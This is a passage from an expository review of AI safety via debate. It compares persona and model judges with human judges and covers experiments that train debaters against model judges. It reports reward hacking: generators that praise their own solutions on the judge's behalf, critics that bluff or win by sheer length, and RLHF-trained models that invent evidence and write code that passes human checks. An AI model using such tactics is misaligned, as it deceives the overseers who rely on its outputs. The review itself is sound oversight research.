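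Even when the models were given people's starting views, their rankings of which comments were convincing did not match people's. The correlation between a person's ranking and the matching persona's was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A model judge can therefore roughly match people's average final opinion while responding to different arguments. Developers who trained debaters on its verdicts would be rewarding arguments that sway the model rather than those that sway people.

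Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models played the person who had posted and judged 3,016 successful replies and as many unsuccessful ones. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178, and even the best misjudged 41 percent of replies. For comparison, the persona judges in the COVID-19 debates would score about 0.32 if true and false verdicts were equally common, but those claims had right answers that a person and a model could each find.

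Some models changed their positions too easily and others too rarely, but the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Agreement among several model judges is therefore weak evidence that people would respond the same way. Replies that introduced new material persuaded people more often, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

Plain models also fail to reproduce the kind of bias that worried debate's inventors. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, mostly small ones without personas, the materials from four political experiments with 8,558 participants. Cues such as party endorsements had shifted the participants' opinions and, in some cases, their ratings of argument strength. No model's opinions closely followed the human pattern, and the models' ratings of argument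 strength matched people's moderately at best.

Giving a model a persona doesn't reliably bring its judgments closer to human ones. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reports that when models rated search results, personas moved GPT-4o's ratings further from human ratings on the queries that needed more interpretation. GPT-4o is also the model used for the COVID-19 personas.

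The choice of model judge can also change which debater looks best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a plain model playing the listener was too easily swayed by a naive persuader, while a simulated listener with explicitly tracked beliefs was not. Swapping one for the other changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. The listener with tracked beliefs scored higher for seeming human, but the scores came from another language model.

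### The case for better simulations

Defenders of simulated participants can accept most of these results. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues for what such simulations could become, so the failures of current personas do not refute it. The best support for simulated participants comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They collected surveys and two-hour interviews from 1,052 US adults and had a model predict the participants' answers to other questions from the General Social Survey. The revised version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model.

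With demographics alone, the model predicted 60.4 percent of answers correctly, barely better than giving everyone the most common answer (59.3 percent). With the interviews and surveys, it reached 72.8 percent. Participants who answered the same questions two weeks later matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 percent of the time, so the model came fairly close to the practical limit. Persona judges may also need to be compared with such a limit. Nobody knows how often the people in the COVID-19 study would have agreed with themselves after a second debate on the same claim. If they would have done so less often, 66 percent agreement would be a better result.

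However, the richer descriptions improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of choices in economic games with real money, and they did not reduce hyper-rationality. Judging a debate also depends on how someone handles new arguments, which a survey of their attitudes may not capture.

A more direct approach is to show the model how a person has judged before. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 trained raters, who compared pairs of AI responses and either chose one or stayed neutral. The version the paper recommends gave the model eight of a rater's past verdicts, along with the rater's spoken explanations. It correctly predicted 58.1 percent of new verdicts about harmlessness and 55.8 percent about helpfulness, compared with 48.2 and 50.0 percent for the same model without examples. Across all versions, a rater's own examples worked better than someone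 else's, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. The COVID-19 study needed this kind of control to show that a persona captured a particular person.

The improvement was still small. Averaged over all versions, the method did not significantly beat guessing each rater's most common answer. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the method predicted their verdict correctly 36 or 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for picking one of the three options at random. But the approach is close to the 2018 plan for models that predict human verdicts, and Rahman and colleagues could try it on the verdicts and written justifications they already have, which include several from each judge.

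*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes correcting personas' ratings without first making the personas accurate. It treats the ratings as informative but biased, and uses a limited set of human ratings to estimate the bias. Suppose persona judges are right in 78 percent of a large set of debates, and people score 8 points lower than the personas on a representative sample of those debates. The simplest correction would estimate human accuracy on the whole set at 70 percent. The full method also allows for a human sample that does not represent the population of interest. The method could make human experiments cheaper, but people would still have to judge some debates under each new condition, and the corrected average would not show which arguments had persuaded them.

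## Training debaters against a model judge

Most of the debaters described so far were finished models, so the judge's verdicts had no effect on how they argued next time. In training, the verdict becomes the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the debater to make arguments like the winning ones more likely. After thousands of adjustments, the debater is good at persuading that particular judge. It may do so by giving better answers or by exploiting the judge's mistakes, depending on which wins more often. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the judge stays as accurate during training as it was at the start.

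None of this requires the judge to resemble a person. In RLAIF, it only has to be accurate.

### The first gain from training

Radhakrishnan (2023) found no strong sign that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported a small gain. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. At each turn the debater wrote two versions of its argument, and they trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side at the end. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the debaters' training never used the correct answers. Training a lone adviser in the same way did not produce a similar improvement.

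The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on the human verdicts collected by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. It was therefore closer than most judges in this literature to the model of human judgement planned in 2018. To check whether the debaters had merely learned this judge's quirks, the team also used GPT-4o, without any such training, as a judge. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for advisers. This suggests that advisers had learned tricks that worked on one judge, while debaters had learned something more general, such as quoting almost twice as much of the story. However, both judges were OpenAI models, and no person judged the trained debaters.

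Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, as after two-turn debates.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In an August 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues asked whether an opponent can stop a model from exploiting the judge that rewards it. They call this exploitation "reward hacking", which means raising the reward without doing the task any better.

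One model acted as both the generator, which solved a mathematics problem, and the critic, which read the solution and argued that the answer was wrong. This model was of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team left unchanged. The first model could reason privately at length in both roles, but the judge saw only the problem, the written solution and the critique.

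The judge evaluated each exchange eight times, and the generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor. If the judge accepted the answer six times, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging gives a smoother signal than a single verdict because the judge can reach different verdicts on the same exchange.

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and each had a known answer. The team used these answers to evaluate the models but kept them out of the main training, since a developer who had the answers would not need a judge. For comparison, it also trained the generator without a critic and, in a separate run, with the true answers as the reward.

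Flash Lite solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems by itself. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward can mean that the solutions are improving or that the judge is getting worse. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

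MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

An invented example shows why simple accuracy would be an inadequate measure. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 7 of the 25 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 83 percent and its MCC is about 0.57. Later, it accepts 74 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy has fallen only to 79 percent, but its MCC has fallen to about 0.34 because it now accepts most of the wrong answers. The share of all answers it accepts has risen from 72 to 94 percent, which would look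 like success on the reward curve.

This is roughly what happened without a critic. The reward kept rising, the MCC fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC took much longer to fall.

### Two points, and a plateau

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent. It reached 74.7 percent with a critic and 77.3 percent with the true answers as the reward. If the last figure is about the best that training could achieve here, the critic recovered

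(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45,

or 45 percent of what the imperfect judge had cost.

That percentage is uncertain because the 77.3 percent comes from a single training run. If the run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37 percent. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledged that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, but attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail.

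Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because the team could find the peaks only by having the answers. A developer training a model on open-ended research or long summaries has little to go by except the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so the developer could not have used it to decide when to stop. With a critic, accuracy leveled off near its highest point and stayed there, so training for too long did little harm. Training with a critic was slower, however, because the team had to use a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems.

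### What the two players learned

Without a critic, the generator gave a wrong answer to a problem about a secretary's in-box. During the day, a boss adds nine numbered letters, one at a time, to the top of a pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, someone learns that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The generator reasoned that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that the secretary would then type letter 9 first. But letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, and counting those cases gives 704. The generator included assurances that its reasoning was sound, and the judge repeated the argument and approved it.

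Such assurances spread quickly. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained statements made on behalf of the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A generator that faced a critic did not show the same habits in its late solutions, though it still took shortcuts. In one of those debates, the generator had to minimize an expression and derived its answer from a condition that every valid case must meet. The critic pointed out that meeting the condition doesn't make a case valid, because at the proposed minimum, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer.

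The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. At first it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even though one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and called misleading the judge a failure of its role. The reward also outweighed the instructions when the team told the generator to produce convincing wrong answers. Training brought the generator's accuracy back to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. However, prompting is a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to correct.

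In a post accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues argue that an unfair critic is tolerable because developers would keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues one side as forcefully as possible, whatever the truth. They admit that their critics fell short of this ideal and often tried to sway the judge by emphasis alone.

### The limit on the critic's words

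In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long answers, which Khan and colleagues had also seen in untrained judges. Because the generator lost almost regardless of what it wrote, it could learn little from losing, and the team's post reports that accuracy collapsed.

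The remedy was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. In OpenAI's physics debates, a tight limit had left honest debaters without enough room to expose an ambiguity.

Adding an opponent did not by itself prevent judge hacking. The critic stopped the generator from exploiting the judge but exploited the judge in a different way, which the researchers then blocked by hand. Kenton and colleagues make the same point, and think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. This failure was easy to see because the critic won almost every time, which was visible in the reward. A critic that misled the judge on one problem in ten might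 not stand out in the reward, and a developer without an answer key could miss it.

### How far the judge limits the training

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The judge then lost accuracy faster, and the amount of debate mattered more. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped further, bringing the generator close to the accuracy it had reached under the standard judge with a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the reply had brought no advantage.

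Earlier experiments with debaters that were not being trained had mostly found that extra rounds did not help model judges, and Elasky and colleagues had left open whether rebuttals might help during training. In this experiment, rebuttals during training did help, for a judge that was too weak to do well without them. The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy, because the critic often invented faults and the generator responded with accusations of its own.

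Another test suggests that the judge limited the critic's progress. The team trained critics on the true answers, with the generator's solutions fixed. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but those rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Evidently the critic could learn which answers were right but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or stuck too closely to its first opinion. By contrast, when Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about stories, accuracy seemed to depend more on the debaters than on the judges.

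Training on only a fifth of the problems sped up the hacking. It also showed that what the generator learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than what it learned about mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because each problem needs its own mathematics, while a weakness in the judge may be present on every problem. A few exploitable cases in a large training set could therefore lead the generator to exploit the judge on many other problems.

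### An experiment in which the critic won

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a concurrent one that had nearly the same design but a more worrying outcome. The generator and critic were versions of Qwen3-30B, an open Chinese model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The generator's accuracy rose, ending higher than it did without a critic but lower than it did when true answers determined the reward.

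In the version where the critic spoke twice, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. The same approach also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly. The published curves come from a single random seed, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

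A generator can improve even as its judge deteriorates because, as in open consultancy, what matters is how much more often the judge rewards right answers than wrong ones. Suppose relentless criticism lowers the share of right answers the judge accepts from 90 to 40 percent, and the share of wrong ones from 40 to 5 percent. Most right answers now fail, but being right still raises the chance of acceptance by 35 percentage points, down from 50. The training procedure also compared eight attempts at the same problem, so harshness that affected all eight equally canceled out.

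The researchers who ran this experiment blamed the game's rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution, set no penalty for false objections, and let the critic speak last. Kenton and colleagues instead point to the starting conditions. Qwen could already solve most of these problems and grade the solutions, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues used more capable models, and their problems left those models room to improve at both solving and criticizing.

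Neither account seems complete. The critic in the Google DeepMind experiment also faced no penalty for false objections and, in the main version, spoke last. It too overwhelmed the judge until the team limited its word count. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words per turn, so the limit may explain much of the difference. Rerunning the Qwen experiment with 100-word critiques would test this. If the explanation is right, the two results conflict less than they appear to, because a critic trained to win learned to exploit the judge in both experiments, and one team contained the problem with a word limit. Carro and colleagues, who cite both experiments, still describe judge exploitation as an open challenge.

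It is also unclear how much the critic's own training contributes. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic worked no better than having no critic, and concluded that the two roles must learn together. They also cite an experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic improved it little further.

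### How many verdicts training needs

Human judges could not easily have supplied the rewards in any of these experiments. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of training on 1,252 questions. They trained the debater on both sides of each question and followed every debate to four different endings, producing about 20,000 verdicts. The Qwen experiment ran 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 over a hundred steps. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues made about six and a half judgements an hour. At that pace, the first experiment would take about 3,100 hours of human work and the second about 7,900, to train debaters that are small by current standards. Asking for eight verdicts on each exchange would increase the work further.

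Human judging would also delay training, because the debaters cannot take their next step until the verdicts on the last one are in. If a person needed only three minutes per debate, 512 debates would take about 26 hours to judge, and the training would need that a hundred times. Kenton and colleagues add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to judge quickly. They see people's role as designing the rules of debate, auditing the results and revising the rules. That reduces the number of human verdicts but doesn't make each one easier, since an auditor still has to recognize a wrong answer that has already convinced a judge.

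The usual compromise, proposed in 2018, is a model judge trained to imitate human verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training against such a judge affects human evaluators when there is no opposing debater. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, rewarded by a model trained to imitate the verdicts in the study by Khan and colleagues. Then 35 people evaluated the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each.

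Training barely changed how often the model's answers were right, but it made people more likely to believe the wrong ones. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0 percent of its answers before and 65.1 percent after. On programming problems, where the reward imitated the simple tests people tend to run, people's error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. Although nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, Wen and colleagues found that it had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the checks people were likely to make.

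### From a model judge to a person

Training against a model can therefore affect people as well, for better or worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a much smaller model to check. Some solutions were meant to be honest, both correct and convincing, and others deceptive, wrong but convincing. Between rounds, the smaller model learned from the known answers. As training continued, people working under time pressure became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the trial with deceptive solutions may have had design flaws. They had not expected a small model to be so useful for predicting what people can follow.

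These findings give some reason to worry about human judges when a model judge fails, but much less reassurance about them when it performs well. The debaters in the Google DeepMind experiment were rewarded for persuading Flash Lite, not people. If people have weaknesses that Flash Lite lacks, the debaters had no incentive to find them, whereas training on human verdicts would provide one. UK AISI's argument about systematic human errors rests on the same possibility.

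The word limit is also suited to one particular judge, because it counters Flash Lite's preference for length. People might need protection from something else, such as a confident tone or an appeal to what they already believe. Flash Lite could also solve two-thirds of the problems without help, which many human judges could not do. When Kenton and colleagues took most of that ability away, its verdicts became less reliable and the critic began to bluff. A person who cannot do competition mathematics may be more like the handicapped judge than the standard one.

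Careful reasoning does not necessarily protect people from arguments aimed at known biases either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges explained their verdicts in their own words. Those who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but arguments of this kind swayed people regardless of the evidence or reasoning they said they had used.

Some of the tricks that worked on Flash Lite, however, might look absurd to a person, who would see at once that a solution contained praise for itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people supervising much more capable systems may fail in different ways from a judge whose design and training data resemble the debaters'. They reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would closely match their experiment. This supports using a model as the supervisor, but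 it doesn't show that a model can stand in for a human judge. Testing that would require showing people debates from early and late in training and comparing their verdicts. Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues did this with models that had no opponent, but Kenton and colleagues report no such comparison for debaters.

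## People helped by debate where most models were not

In a study published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates from the same collection. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while most of the models did not improve and some got worse. The title generalizes this to a contrast between humans, who correct their judgments through debate, and weaker AI models, which do not. The results support the claim about humans better than the claim about models.

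### Little-known topics and no hidden text

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that the team expected most people to know little about, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic, the team wrote one true and one false general belief, then ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. For supersonic aircraft, the false general belief was that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One question on that topic was about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the government held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false answer was that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when such flights proved unviable.

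Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judge could see all the text the debaters saw, so their only advantages were knowledge and skill at arguing. Each debater also had to argue from the general belief that matched its answer. Carro and colleagues imposed this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words. In the aircraft debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the dishonest side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The rule may also have made lying harder, since without it a debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about the policy.

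Judges chose an answer and rated their confidence before reading anything and again afterwards, so the first answer gave an unaided baseline for each judge on each question. The team recruited about 690 people through Prolific, each for only one session, and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. The models gave more than 75,000 judgements.

### Which way people changed their minds

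Ninety-two people answered a question before and after reading a debate about it. Thirty-eight were right before the debate, and 53 were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests).

Another 80 people questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Of those who started out wrong, 41 percent switched, as did 44 percent of those who started out right. People who heard two debaters mostly switched to the right answer, with 35 percent of those who started out wrong changing their answer, compared with 11 percent of those who started out right. Average confidence still rose more with an adviser, from 57 to 73 points out of 100, than with debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

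People still weren't good at the task after a debate. Their accuracy was 57.6 percent, which with 92 judges has a margin of error of about ten points, so the result is compatible with guessing. They had started below 50 percent, presumably because the team wrote the false answers to sound plausible. Accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among those who held the false general belief and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among those who held the true one, though neither change is significant by itself.

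The 16-point gain is also probably too high as an estimate of what debate does for people. Two further groups read debates in the same way before going on to discuss them. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points among the 127 people in one group and by 3.8 points among the 105 in the other. Neither rise was significant. Pooling all three groups gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, a gain of about ten points. The headline figure comes from the group that started lowest and gained most. (All the group sizes in the results add up to 493, not 507, but the missing 14 people could not change much.)

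### Debate against consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy does not, because the change was statistically significant for debate but not for consultancy. This does not show that the two procedures differ in their effect. They report a direct test between their two debate conditions, but none between debate and consultancy among people.

Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after consultancy. In a rough test based on the published figures, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time in groups of this size. Comparing gains in accuracy instead gives a p-value of about 0.03, before correcting for the study's many other tests. The groups were also poorly matched, with 60 percent of the people in consultancy holding the true general belief, compared with 51 percent in debate. Average pay was £11.48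 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. Debate's advantage is plausible because earlier human experiments on hidden-text tasks had results in the same direction, but this experiment adds only modest support.

The evidence that corrections carry over to related questions is weaker still. In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one from the same topic. After the debate about US policy, for example, the new question might be whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the benefit transfers. But the uncertainty on the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so there may have been no transfer, and 58.4 percent was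 not significantly better than chance.

### Votes and conversations

UK AISI had asked in its research agenda whether judges should pool their verdicts, weight them by confidence or discuss a case first. Carro and colleagues tried all three with human judges.

Voting gave the highest accuracy in the study's human results. The team sorted 216 existing participants into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same question, then counted their verdicts. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 percent. The gain after debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028), but weighting added only two correct groups out of 72 after the debate.

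Taking the majority vote of three judges improved on single judges by about as much as it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors and the pooled accuracy of 58.6 percent, the majority would be right 63 percent of the time. Voting could help only after the debate had raised individual accuracy above 50 percent, because single judges were right slightly less than half the time before it.

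Conversation did not significantly improve people's accuracy in either of two conditions. In one, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who kept the discussion moving. Their accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose by five points. In the other, each person talked with two models that argued for opposite answers, without being told what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which was not significant.

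After a debate, however, people's more confident verdicts were right more often. In a pooled sample, 74.0 percent of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61.3 percent of all verdicts.

### Models that already knew most of the answers

The table compares people with model judges that had no assigned belief. The last two columns are calculated from the published switching rates, which Carro and colleagues did not report for the three small open models.

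| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | – | – |
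| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain (p = 0.044) and Gemma's loss (p < 0.01) were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was close to significant (p = 0.068). The model declined about as much in consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent (p = 0.041), so debate gave it no advantage over listening to a single adviser.

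Every model except Gemma was at least as accurate as people after the debate, and the larger ones were far more accurate. The five larger models gave only 115 wrong first answers out of 980. As a group, they corrected 42 of these, or 37 percent, almost the same rate as people, although Claude Sonnet 4 clearly did worse. The five models abandoned 5 percent of their right answers, a smaller share than people did.

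Their average accuracy barely moved because a judge who is usually right has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. If a judge starts with accuracy a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share l of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − al.

With the human rates from the table and a starting accuracy of 85 percent, the formula gives 0.15 × 0.35 − 0.85 × 0.11, a loss of about four points. People who switched at those rates would therefore also have become less accurate if they had started where Claude Sonnet 4 did, although people who knew that much would probably give up fewer right answers. The rates are also rough, since some rest on fewer than twenty wrong answers and each model judged every debate twice, with the arguments in both orders.

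A change in a model's answer may not come from the debate, because the instructions also changed. The first instructions asked only for a choice and a confidence rating, while the final ones asked the judge to reason step by step. They also told the judge to rely only on its earlier belief and the arguments, and to set aside its general knowledge. If the models without an assigned belief received the same wording, they were told to ignore the knowledge that had made their first answers so accurate. The human participants could not look anything up, but they were free to use what they knew.

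The small open models had a different problem, a bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3 percent of the time when the honest argument came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent. Averaged over both orders, Llama was less accurate with debate than on its own, but it was more accurate when the honest argument came first. These models do look unfit to judge debates, though mainly because of this crude bias, which people showed little of when they judged debates for Khan and colleagues.

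### Beliefs assigned by instruction

Carro and colleagues knew the models had little room to improve. To give them more mistakes to correct, they told each model judge that it held either the true or the false general belief about the topic and asked it to respond authentically from that perspective. About half of the judges therefore began with the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy before and after debate, with people sorted by the belief they actually held.

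| Judge | True belief | False belief | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100.0% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

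Debate significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained ten points (p < 0.001), and GPT-4o, which gained seven (p = 0.022). Both gains are close to the pooled gain for people. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was still wrong four times out of five when given the false belief, and the other models with false beliefs corrected themselves less or got worse.

It is hard to tell whether a model that keeps its assigned belief is failing to learn from the debate or following its instructions. The judges had to answer from the assigned perspective but could revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues concede that a model might find these instructions contradictory. The debates may have added to the problem, because each debater argued openly from one of the two general beliefs, which showed the judge which answer went with its assigned belief. That could explain why GPT-5.2 judges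 moved towards their assigned belief whether it was true or false. Consultancy moved Claude Sonnet 4 away from its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent when the belief was true and rose from 11 to 21 percent when it was false, as would happen if the model deferred to the adviser.

The assigned beliefs also influenced the models' answers more than real beliefs influenced people's. Before the debate, people's answers matched their general belief 67 percent of the time, while the models' answers matched theirs 87 percent of the time. A person who wrongly thinks that supersonic aircraft never worked may still half remember the ban, but a model instructed to hold that view mostly answered as if nothing else it knew mattered. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges with personas were more accurate than people after the debate. In this experiment they ended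 near the human level, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the induced beliefs override what the model knows to different degrees.

Confidence was misleading for the same reason. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments with panels of models, the score was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with true beliefs and between 0.10 and 0.37 for judges with false beliefs, who were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Keeping only confident verdicts worked for people, but with these judges it would have tended to keep the wrong answers.

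With the small open models the team went further and altered the model's internal activity. They first measured how that activity differed when the model played one of twenty characters, such as an astronomer or a person afraid of flying, and when it answered as its usual self. This gave a direction v for each character. During judging they applied the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the model's activity at a given layer and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far it points in the character's direction. If that value falls below the threshold τ, the rule raises it to τ. Otherwise it changes nothing. This technique, called persona capping, worked poorly by itself, with answers matching the intended belief only 58 percent of the time. Together with written instructions and a demographic persona, the match reached 79 percent. It didn't make debate any more useful. Averaged over the models,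 accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after debate whichever method the team used. Qwen with a false belief and all three interventions went from 30.7 to 4.1 percent and never once switched to the right answer. Capping also seems to have damaged what Gemma knew, since its judges with true beliefs started out less accurate than Gemma with no assigned belief.

### Panels of models

The team then put models on panels of three or seven, with either the true or the false belief given to one more judge than the other. Most panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. With three judges, simple voting rose from 50.5 percent before the debate to 53.8 percent after it, and confidence-weighted voting rose from 52.5 to 55.3 percent. Neither gain was significant, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three.

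This design left voting little chance to help. Simple voting by three model judges was right 95 percent of the time after the debate when most of them had been assigned the true belief, and 12 percent of the time when most had been assigned the false one. Because the two kinds of majority were equally common, the average had to stay near 50 percent unless the debate overturned the assigned beliefs. The human groups were split the same way, but people held their beliefs less firmly, and even the groups with a false majority improved from 19 to 42 percent. The difference between human and model voting therefore largely repeats the earlier finding that debate helped people but not most models, and is little evidence about panels as such.

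*SLMJury* (2026) provides better evidence that panels of models add little. In it, small models judged whether answers were correct, without being assigned any beliefs. The best jury of three reached 89.61 percent, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. When the judges argued with each other, they did slightly worse than the best of them did alone.

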